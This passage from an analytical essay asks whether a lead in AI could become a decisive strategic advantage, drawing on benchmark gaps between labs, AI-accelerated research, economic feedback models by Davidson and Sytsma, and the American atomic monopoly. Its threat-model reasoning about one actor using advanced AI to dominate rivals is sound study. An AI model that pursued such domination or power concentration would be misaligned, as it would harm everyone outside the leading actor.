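| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 days |

After GPT-4, rivals took between three weeks and three and a half months to catch up with OpenAI. OpenAI kept its lead mostly by releasing a better model around the time they caught up, much as Samsung did with memory chips.

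These head starts are shorter than the six months in Bostrom's example of a lead long enough for a decisive advantage. If the follower in that example were only two months behind, it would enter the fast phase of growth a month before the leader finished it.

### The rankings in late 2026

The leaders were still close together in the autumn of 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on Epoch AI's index in September, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. At the usual rate of progress, two points are worth about seven weeks. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 was three points ahead, which may matter more for AI research. By November their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, held the top two places, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

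First place changed even faster on a separate index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that independently tests AI models. The lead went from Anthropic to Google and back in about two weeks. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's best model with 50. The next day, Artificial Analysis put Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon first, although only selected users could try it. By 11 November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led with 65 (O'Shei, 2026). Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on 17 November and Google's new Gemini 4 Neon third a day later.

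Which model leads also depends on the test. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but found it weak at software engineering. Six models from five companies each came first on at least one of the nine tests that made up the Artificial Analysis index of 27 October. One was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

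Some of these leads are expensive. Fable 5.2 scored 65 but took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting but only 35 at its lowest, which cost a tenth as much. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within three points of Opus 5.5's best score for about an eighth of the cost. A developer that wants to run thousands of copies might get more work done on the same budget with the slightly weaker model.

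### How far behind Chinese and open models are

Gaps between countries have lasted longer than gaps between the leading companies. Epoch AI found that every model to top its index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to have nearly closed that gap when it came third on the Artificial Analysis index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that the size of the gap depends on whether one asks how long ago American models reached Kimi K3's score or how long Chinese models will need to reach the best American score. By the first measure, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, based on a preliminary estimate of its score.

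scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would take about 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Moonshot would take about eight and a half months if it continued on its own, steeper trend. This forward-looking gap is the better measure of a head start, but it is a forecast until the follower catches up.

The two indexes disagree partly because Artificial Analysis then gave 58% of its index's weight to short coding tasks and tasks that models carry out as agents, and Kimi K3 was strong at both. If each index's trend continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but would never catch up on Epoch AI's.

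Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained model. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, with a capability gap of 8 points.

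At 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months of progress. Both figures can be right because models improve in jumps. If the best closed model goes from 150 to 158 in one release, an open model that scores 151 four months later is four months behind by the calendar but still 7 points short. It may need much longer than four months to close that gap.

The gap was once wider. On a combination of four benchmarks, SemiAnalysis found that open models did not catch up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. GPT-4o's lead over open models lasted seven months, until DeepSeek, another Chinese company, matched it with an open model in December 2024.

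Public benchmarks probably make followers look closer than they are, because developers can train their models to do well on tests that anyone can see. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones and found that open models were 4–6 months behind on the public tests and 8–10 months behind on the private ones. Artificial Analysis revised its index in October 2026, moving most of the weight to tests with private questions or answers, and the best open model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. The new tests also covered different skills, so secrecy may not explain the whole change. Also in October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cyber security at six to seven months.

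Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's main index in October, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index in November, 19 points higher. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on another Artificial Analysis measure, the Progress Index. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin) had predicted that open models would reach the frontier that day.

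### How followers catch up, and what may be stopping them

Reasoning models show how quickly rivals can follow once they have seen that an approach works. About four months after OpenAI released the first reasoning models, DeepSeek released its own, R1, which scored higher on Epoch AI's index than OpenAI's o1-mini. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so other developers could build on it directly.

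Knowledge also moves with people. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and it was their company that ended GPT-4's year in first place.

A follower can also use a stronger model to train its own, which is called distillation. It trains its model to imitate the stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, or has the stronger model grade its model's work. Anthropic has repeatedly traced such efforts to Chinese developers, according to scaling01, but nobody outside those companies knows how much they gained. Since about the autumn of 2025, Chinese developers have made faster measured progress than American ones. This might be because of distillation, or because it is easier to follow a path that someone else has shown to work. Distillation requires a stronger model, so it probably does more to help a follower approach the leader than to help it pass.

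Finally, most developers depend on the same few chip suppliers. If Nvidia makes a better chip, both the leader and its rivals can buy it. An AI developer therefore gains no lasting advantage from better chips unless it can make its own, buy most of the supply or count on a government to stop others from buying them.

Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses access to this computing power.

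Leading companies also share less than they used to, and most no longer disclose how large their models are or how much computing they use. They can also keep their strongest models private for a while, which prevents rivals from distilling them, or training other models on their outputs. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed so close partly because American companies were holding back better models.

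Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed models have another advantage because their developers could train them directly on user feedback. A popular model would then improve faster and attract more users. Some early species keep their place through similar advantages that grow with size. This feedback might not put any one company far ahead, because OpenAI and Google both have enormous numbers of users.

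These changes would mostly hurt developers outside the leading group. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all buy or make advanced chips, and each can still hire the others' researchers. The leading companies could therefore stay close to one another while other developers fall further behind.

### Leads in users and revenue

OpenAI was an early leader in business terms, and its lead in users has lasted much longer than any of its models' leads in capability. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was still the most widely used AI assistant four years later.

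OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October. The gap between the two is larger than it looks, because a monthly count includes people who don't use the app every week. Gemini's weekly total must therefore be lower than its monthly total, perhaps much lower.

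Gemini had 650 million monthly users a year earlier, so it grew by 54%. ChatGPT had just over 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). If nearly all of OpenAI's current users use ChatGPT, it has grown by almost 50% since then. Google is adding users quickly, but its user count has barely risen relative to OpenAI's.

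Most users evidently do not switch whenever a better model appears. In Epoch AI's surveys, use of Anthropic's Claude rose by more than 40% in the spring of 2026 but remained far below ChatGPT's. The difference between the best and third-best models may be too small to notice on everyday questions, and people's habits and saved conversations discourage switching.

Revenue depends on who the users are as well as how many there are, so a company can become very large without having the most users. In Epoch AI's surveys, about 80% of weekly Claude users lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year, compared with 37% of Meta AI's. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

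Anthropic still had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts. Unlike Samsung in memory chips, an AI developer that loses money while it leads has to persuade investors to pay for its next model, and those investors could also back a rival.

### What public rankings miss

Rankings of released models can put the companies in the wrong order. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and 15 weeks before it released Fable 5, a model of similar ability. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would have scored about 161 on Epoch AI's index, where OpenAI led the public ranking in March with 158. Anthropic may therefore have been ahead that spring, unless OpenAI had an equally good unreleased model. The six-week delay before the announcement was almost as long as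 a typical model stays in first place.

There is little public evidence about how unreleased models compare. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This suggests that the two were close in at least one advanced skill with major security uses. However, the companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the discoveries were equally difficult or how far apart in time they were. Evidence of this kind also favours cases in which the leaders are close, because there would have been no joint statement if only one company had made such a discovery.

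Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 175 would score 99.3% and a model at 180 would score 99.8%, so a gap worth more than four months of progress would appear as a difference of less than one percentage point. Artificial Analysis dropped a well-known science test, GPQA Diamond, in September 2026 because it had become too easy for the best models. But new tests take time to build, and until they are ready, the leading models may look closer together than they are.

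All these leads date from a period when people still did much of the research. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A lead might last much longer, or end much sooner, once AI can do the research by itself.

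## Models in which an AI lead grows over time

Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a developer could gain a decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff because AI that speeds up research could turn a lead of a few months into years' worth of progress. For example, if a developer is three months ahead when its AI takes over most of its research and speeds it up tenfold, then by the time a rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made as much progress as it used to make in 30 months.

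If the rival's own AI now speeds up its research tenfold too, the rival needs three months to reach the leader's current position, the same as before. If its research never speeds up, it needs 30 months, and the lead grows each month by another nine months' worth of progress at the old pace. If the speed-up had come from a discovery that both developers could use at once, the rival would have covered the original gap in about nine days.

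Kokotajlo's later correction, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, compares public discoveries to a strong wind pushing two accelerating cars, one a few seconds ahead of the other. If the wind supplies 90% of the acceleration, the lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time. A developer with 30 secret ideas is three years ahead of a rival that finds 10 ideas a year, but less than four months ahead of one that finds 100.

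The share of progress that the leader makes by itself matters a great deal. Kokotajlo guessed that if a takeoff lasted several years, doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably be enough to give a company a decisive advantage. He also listed forces that could lengthen a lead. For example, the leader could lobby for rules that hinder competitors, and being known as the leader could make it easier to attract talent and investment.

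### How much AI speeds up research now

AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The estimate came from METR, a group that independently evaluates AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

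Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep other AI developers from using its confidential information to speed up their own work, and a lead would need that kind of secrecy to last.

If AI doubles the speed of research, a three-month lead is worth only six months of progress at the old pace. But the speed-up could compound, since better AI would accelerate the next round of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that naively extrapolating this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year.

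Limited computing power may slow this down. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model implies that the researcher's total output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, because some of the new code may be long-winded or barely useful. METR (2026) asked technical staff separately about the speed and the value of their work, because people with AI do some extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth their time.

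Researchers also need computers to run experiments. Kwa uses a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up of progress = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With no extra computing power, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress only about 1.8 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to make researchers about 66 times as productive, if the formula holds that far. A rival with no help from AI could match the 1.8-fold speed-up with about 3.6 times as much computing power. Rivals can therefore partly make up for weaker AI with more chips, if they can get them.

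METR's figure also covers only one company. According to Mowshowitz, it is consistent with what both Anthropic and OpenAI have been saying. If OpenAI's research has sped up by as much, the capability gap between the two companies could grow even if the follower still needed only weeks or a few months to catch up, as in recent years.

### When a bigger economy grows faster

Tom Davidson extended the idea of a compounding lead to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. Advanced AI could change this by letting countries turn output directly into more labour, in the form of AI and robots. That labour would produce still more output, so an economy's growth rate would rise with its size.

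Davidson models this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets how strongly size raises growth. If one bloc starts with 60% of world output and 6% annual growth, while everyone else starts with 40% and 4%, the leading bloc's share rises to 69% after 10 years, 86% after 15 and 93% after 16. Under the equation, its output becomes infinite before year 17, so physical limits would have to slow growth before that.

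The example gives the leader more than half of the world economy because the other countries, by trading with one another, would outgrow a smaller leader. The United States has about a quarter, so the other countries would together form an economy three times as large. But Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly lift the United States above half. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would go from 25% to 73%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

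Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have the larger economy, and if growth were fast enough, it could recover the loss within weeks or months. It might also get favourable terms just by threatening a break.

Davidson considers the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. American AI companies would have strong reasons to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. An American AI might direct a German factory that builds advanced robots, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that a leading country could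 probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks an alliance that excludes authoritarian countries is most likely to try this, perhaps by extending existing export controls on chips.

A temporary lead might also become permanent through niche preemption, if the leader used it to take something that others could never get back. For example, less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that briefly produced 90% of world output might claim most of the sun's remaining energy, and still hold it after rivals had copied all its technology. However, Davidson leaves open whether one country could take more than its economic share if others saw what it was doing.

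### Whether copying would speed up too

Kokotajlo and Davidson argued about the spread of technology in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* Kokotajlo's main point was that people steal and copy technology at a human pace. If the leader's progress is 100 times as fast as normal, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress. Engineers elsewhere would still need months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete.

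Spying might also become harder once AI systems do nearly all the research, because few employees would know the important secrets. Davidson agreed but doubted that spying had ever mattered as much as selling and publishing. For instance, OpenAI's announcement of o1 made similar models easier to build because it revealed what to aim for.

Davidson also objected that followers would have their own AI. Someone who copies a product starts with clues that its inventor lacked, so if AI speeds up invention 100-fold, it should speed up copying at least as much. Kokotajlo accepted this for rivals with equally good AI, but thought a rival six months behind would have much weaker systems. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write, the AI of a project six months behind has not yet matched the best human researchers when the leader's progress reaches 100 times the normal speed. Davidson estimated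 that such a gap could give the leader the equivalent of 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He accepted that copying could then be too slow.

Their remaining disagreement was mostly about factories. Davidson thought software progress might run out while the leader was still building up its industry. Followers could then get equally good AI and have years to catch up in manufacturing. Kokotajlo expected rapid software progress and rapid industrial growth to overlap, so that the leader would already own more than half of the most useful physical capital when its rivals' AI caught up. Davidson agreed that this would be enough for the leader to outgrow the rest, but was less confident that factories could multiply so quickly.

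A single company would have to grow very fast to overtake the rest of the world. Davidson supposes that it buys $1 trillion of machines and buildings and then has nine months before it loses its monopoly on the best AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double nearly nine times, or about once a month. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate, overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years. He later added that the AI available just after a software boom would be more capable than the AI assumed in that estimate, which makes much faster doubling more plausible.

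Established firms could also demand a large share of the gains. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it could hold out for better terms because it could wait six months and deal with the second-place developer instead. Kokotajlo thought a leader with superintelligence would find ways around ASML, for example by buying it, hacking it or hiring its staff. But he conceded that a rival with more computing power could overcome even a large lead. In one example, Israel is six months ahead with 5% of the world's computing power, and the United States has more than ten times as much. He concluded that the United States would catch up fairly quickly.

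### Three gaps that can feed one another

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, sets out when an economic lead of this kind grows and when it fades. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as one where economic feedback keeps widening the gap between leader and follower until the follower cannot restore the balance. The term does not imply that the leader can coerce anyone.

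The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap is how much more widely its economy uses AI, and the hardware gap is how much more capacity it has to run AI. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so zero means the blocs are equal and 0.7 means the leader is at about twice the follower's level.

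At first the leader gets an outside boost in all three. Once the boost fades, and if there is plenty of hardware, the technology gap T and the deployment gap D change according to

dT/dt = bD − aT

dD/dt = cT − eD

The follower's copying and research shrink the technology gap at the rate a, and the spread of AI through its economy shrinks the deployment gap at the rate e. Meanwhile the leader learns from using AI widely, which widens the technology gap at the rate b, and better technology encourages wider use, which widens the deployment gap at the rate c. (Sytsma writes c as ρ, but it has nothing to do with niche overlap.)

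Imagine a steady deployment gap of 1. It can sustain a technology gap of b/a, since that is where learning and copying balance. A technology gap of that size can in turn sustain a deployment gap of (b/a) × (c/e). If this is less than 1, each trip around the loop leaves a smaller gap than before, so the lead fades. When a and e are both positive, the gap therefore closes only if

a × e > b × c

Sytsma gives example values for several possible futures. In the "scaling wall", AI progress slows and followers catch up easily. In the "development flywheel", followers also catch up quickly, but wide use improves the technology so much that catching up quickly hardly helps them. The "stable gap" lies between these two.

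| Example | a × e | b × c | With plentiful hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | gap closes |
| Stable gap | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | gap widens |
| Development flywheel | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | gap widens |

In the flywheel model, the gaps in technology and deployment double about every year, whereas in the scaling wall model they eventually halve about every four years. A leader that started 10% ahead in both would be 21% ahead after one year of the flywheel and more than 20 times as far along as the follower after five. The lead grows this much even though the follower copies the leader throughout and AI is not used for AI research.

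Hardware is seldom plentiful, however, and a shortage changes the result. A leader that runs out of chips or electricity cannot widen its deployment gap any faster than its hardware gap, and it learns only from the AI it can actually run. It can then pull further ahead only by spending its extra income on more hardware, much as Samsung used the profits from one generation of memory chips to develop the next. If the hardware gap shrinks at a rate k by itself and grows at a rate m for each unit of the income gap, the main condition for the lead to fade becomes

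a × (k − m) > b × m

With Sytsma's values for the stable gap, this is 0.015 against 0.01, so the hardware shortage keeps the lead from growing. It also fades extremely slowly, taking more than 30 years to halve. In the flywheel, the comparison is 0.02 against 0.09, and the gap still widens, but it takes four or five years to double instead of one. (Both results assume that investment responds quickly to higher productivity. When hardware is plentiful, slower investment delays the income gap but cannot stop it from growing.)

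### The same condition in ecology

The two-species competition model has a condition of the same form. The order of arrival can decide the winner only if α₁₂ × α₂₁ is greater than α₁₁ × α₂₂, which means that niche overlap is above 1. In both models, an early advantage can reinforce itself only when two quantities affect each other more strongly than they limit themselves.

RAND's two gaps help each other grow, while competing species harm each other, but mutual harm can also create a reinforcing loop. When species 1 suppresses species 2, it reduces the harm that species 2 does to it, which can help species 1 grow and suppress species 2 further.

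The resemblance doesn't go much further. The two quantities in the ecological model are the populations of the rival species, while in RAND's they are two kinds of lead that one bloc holds over the other. A winning species stops growing when it fills its habitat, but the leads in RAND's model can grow without limit.

The ecological model has a second measure, the fitness ratio, that lets a sufficiently better latecomer win whatever the order of arrival. Sytsma's equations have no equivalent. Once the leader's initial boost fades, both blocs follow the same rules, and the follower can catch up but never overtake. The equations therefore show only when a lead survives against an equal rival, and can't represent a case like the quagga mussels, which displaced established zebra mussels because they were better competitors.

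### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right values for these rates, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, and drew most of the values at random from wide ranges. The leader's initial boost lasted between 3 and 24 months.

| Length of boost | Investment responds | Gap closes | Gap widens, income below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
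| 3 months | slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |

Roughly 20% of runs converged, whether the head start was long or short. A longer head start mainly made the gap widen more. To reach a 100-fold income gap in 20 years, the leader's economy has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

In the middle group of runs, where the gap widened without reaching 100-fold, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years, roughly what a growth advantage of 1.3 percentage points a year would produce. Sytsma still counts these runs as a decisive economic advantage because the feedback was widening the gap, but the follower would hardly be powerless after two decades.

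Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had self-reinforcing technology. In these runs *a* is negative, meaning that a better AI widens its own lead, as in an intelligence explosion. Almost all the others depended on reinvestment in hardware, and only two runs reached a 100-fold gap through the flywheel alone. A shorter article by Sytsma, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

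Sytsma then tested whether the follower could have prevented the 100-fold gap, in the runs that reached it, by acting once the leader's income was five times its own. The more effective package of measures slowed the leader's technology and restricted its hardware. In its strongest form, it worked in 93% of runs without self-reinforcing technology but only 12% of runs with it. Acting earlier raised the 12% to only about 25%. A lead that depends on hardware therefore seems much easier to break than one that depends on AI improving itself, at least for a follower that controls something the leader needs to buy.

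### How far the assumptions decide the results

Sytsma says that the results, including the 20% and 80%, are conditional on the model and are not a forecast. The way the simulations choose their values is a strong reason to agree.

The parameter for self-reinforcement, −a in the equations above, is equally likely to take any value between −0.30 and 0.50, and 62.5% of that range is positive. A positive value always makes the gap widen, because the other forces in the model are too weak to cancel it. So 62.5% of runs diverge by assumption, whatever values the other parameters take.

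The other ranges favour divergence too. When technology does not reinforce itself, a × e cannot exceed 0.108, while b × c averages 0.25. With plentiful hardware, about 86% of these runs would also diverge, and only about 5% of all runs would converge. The reported share of converging runs is higher, at 20%, because hardware shortages slow the leader. Sytsma acknowledges that b and c have no empirical precedent and lets each range from zero to one.

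The upper limit of 0.50 has a more detailed justification, but it depends on guesses. Recent AI software has doubled in efficiency about every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale. Sytsma assumes that automating research makes this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after rivals have copied what they can:

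0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

If only a tenth of the lead survived copying, the limit would be about 0.2, and self-reinforcing technology would appear in 40% of runs instead of 62.5%. The 62.5% figure therefore depends on assuming that a quarter survives, and how much survives is disputed.

The model also uses this number inconsistently, because the calculation gives a yearly addition to the technology gap, but the equation multiplies the number by the gap's current size. The two agree only when the gap is 1, which means the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Compared with the calculation, the equation makes self-reinforcement weaker at smaller gaps and stronger at larger ones.

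The finding about longer head starts follows largely from the form of the equations. In a linear model like this one, a larger initial gap makes every later gap proportionally larger, but it doesn't affect whether the gaps grow or shrink. So this model could not have shown that a lead has to reach a certain length before it lasts.

Runs with self-reinforcing technology were far more likely to reach a 100-fold gap, so its importance isn't just a result of how often it was drawn. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had it, and 1,942 of those, or nearly 80%, reached that gap. Of the roughly 1,500 others, 82 did, or about 5%. In the model, then, AI that improves itself is by far the strongest route to an extreme lead. Estimating how likely that route is requires evidence from outside the model, such as METR's measurements, and depends on whether rivals' AI improves itself at the same time.

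### If the size of the gap affects catching up

Sytsma's equations also assume that followers catch up at the same proportional rate however far behind they are. In a footnote, Sytsma considers what would happen if catching up became easier as the gap grew, for example because a distant follower has more to copy. Fewer leads would widen, and those that did would eventually level off instead of growing without limit.

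How soon the lead levelled off would matter a great deal. In the flywheel model, suppose the follower's catch-up rates start at 0.2 and rise by 0.1 for each unit of the gap. The gap stops widening when the rates reach 0.9, which happens at a gap of 7, with the leader's technology about 1,100 times as good as the follower's. If the rates rise by 0.5 per unit instead, the gap stops widening at 1.4, with the leader's technology about four times as good. The first lead might still be decisive, while the second looks more like a large but bounded one.

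Catching up could also become harder as the gap grows. Bostrom compares followers to cyclists, who get shelter only if they stay close behind the leader, and Kokotajlo argues that a rival with six-month-old AI would copy too slowly to keep up. If b and c are both 0.1, and the catch-up rates start at 0.2 but fall by 0.1 for each unit of the gap, a gap below 1 closes and a gap above 1 widens. A leader would lose its lead if its technology and deployment were both twice as good as the follower's, but keep it if both were three times as good. The length of a head start could then decide whether the lead lasted, as it did in the ecological contest where the weaker species needed time to outnumber its rival by 2.5 to 1.

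## From a technological lead to control over rivals

A leader could become far richer than its rivals, as in Sytsma's simulations, and still be unable to control them. A decisive strategic advantage requires enough superiority to dominate the world, and taking over a habitat or a market rarely brings anything close to that.

### What a winner usually cannot do

Most winners dominate only part of the territory. Quagga mussels took over most of the Great Lakes, but zebra mussels are still common in the shallow western part of Lake Erie. Red squirrels survive in conifer forests, where grey squirrels compete poorly. A company that loses one market can often sell something else, and its engineers can take their skills to another employer.

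Winning companies also have to obey laws they did not make. Samsung cannot seize a competitor's factory or forbid it to design a better chip, because courts and police would intervene. Even at its strongest, Samsung never came near passing Pimpale's test in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, which requires that kind of power over every rival.

Advanced AI might remove these limits because one system could be good at nearly everything. Suppose a country can stay independent by holding out in any one of five areas, such as finance, cyber security, intelligence, conventional war and nuclear deterrence. If a leader has an 80% chance of prevailing in each, and the five contests are independent, it has only a 33% chance of prevailing in all five. But if the same AI decides every contest, success in one makes success in the others more likely, and the overall chance could approach 80%.

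Our own species is probably the best precedent for turning a technological lead into control over rivals. Most animals dominate only where their bodies suit the conditions. People used fire, clothing and tools to live almost everywhere, and many large animals now survive only where people let them. People arrived late in most of those places, so their success isn't evidence that a head start is valuable. It does suggest that general intelligence can overcome the local limits that normally protect a dominant species' rivals.

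Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) apply similar reasoning to war in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They think the ability to develop and field new weapons faster than everyone else would matter more than any single new weapon. A country that worked out how to stop one generation of drones might then face a different kind of weapon.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The closest historical test case is the American monopoly on atomic weapons. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates it from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949. That is a little over four years, about eight times the lead in Bostrom's example.

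The arsenal was small for most of that time. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter on the military balance of the period, puts it at two weapons in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Few people in the government knew the number. When President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947, he "looked grim and gray", according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Planners thought they needed about 400 bombs.

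The bombs would also have been hard to use. From 1946 to mid-1948, only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and these had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. In 1948, it took 39 people nearly two days to assemble one bomb. All the teams together could prepare two a day, so 50 would have taken more than three weeks. Late that year, General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack. No crew hit its target, and half of the 303 runs missed by more than 3 kilometres.

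Meanwhile, a policy document that Truman approved in November 1948 estimated that the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in about six months. American planners expected to retreat, bomb Soviet industry and then raise an army to finish the war on the ground. They did not expect the bombs to win it alone. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a 1949 military study which found that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of the country's industry and might make its people more willing to fight.

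The United States also had little political will to start such a war. Some senior officers favoured attacking before the Soviet Union could build its own bomb. In 1947 a board that had evaluated atomic tests recommended being ready to strike first, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought Truman should consider it. Gentile explains that the idea never became official policy, partly because it went against a strong American ideal of never striking first. When General Orvil Anderson publicly recommended a preventive war in 1950, the head of the Air Force removed him from his post.

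Spies helped to end the monopoly by passing on information that guided the Soviet bomb programme. It is uncertain how much time this saved, but even a year or two would have mattered because the American arsenal grew about 19-fold between 1946 and 1949. If it had merely doubled every year after that, it would have passed 400 bombs by about early 1951.

The American lead in capability was therefore still growing when the head start ended. One successful test did not give the Soviet Union an arsenal or the aircraft to deliver it, so Pimpale counts the American advantage as lasting until the mid-1950s.

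### Whether the monopoly could have been decisive

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb can be read as evidence that even a long lead in a terrifying weapon does not bring control over rivals. While only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union kept its hold on Eastern Europe and, in June 1948, cut the land routes to the Western-occupied parts of Berlin.

Alternatively, the lead might have been decisive if the United States had used it. Soviet leaders were cautious. They dropped their request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew from Iran in 1946 and accepted defeat in Berlin when the Americans got around the blockade. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes some of this restraint to the monopoly, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed a nuclear response in their decisions about Berlin.

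The first reading fits the arsenal of the 1940s better. The United States could have done terrible damage with 50 or even 170 bombs, but would still have had to defeat the Red Army and govern a hostile country. The second reading becomes more plausible in the early 1950s, when there were more bombs and better aircraft. But it still requires a president willing to accept the deaths, and Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, balked at the number expected.

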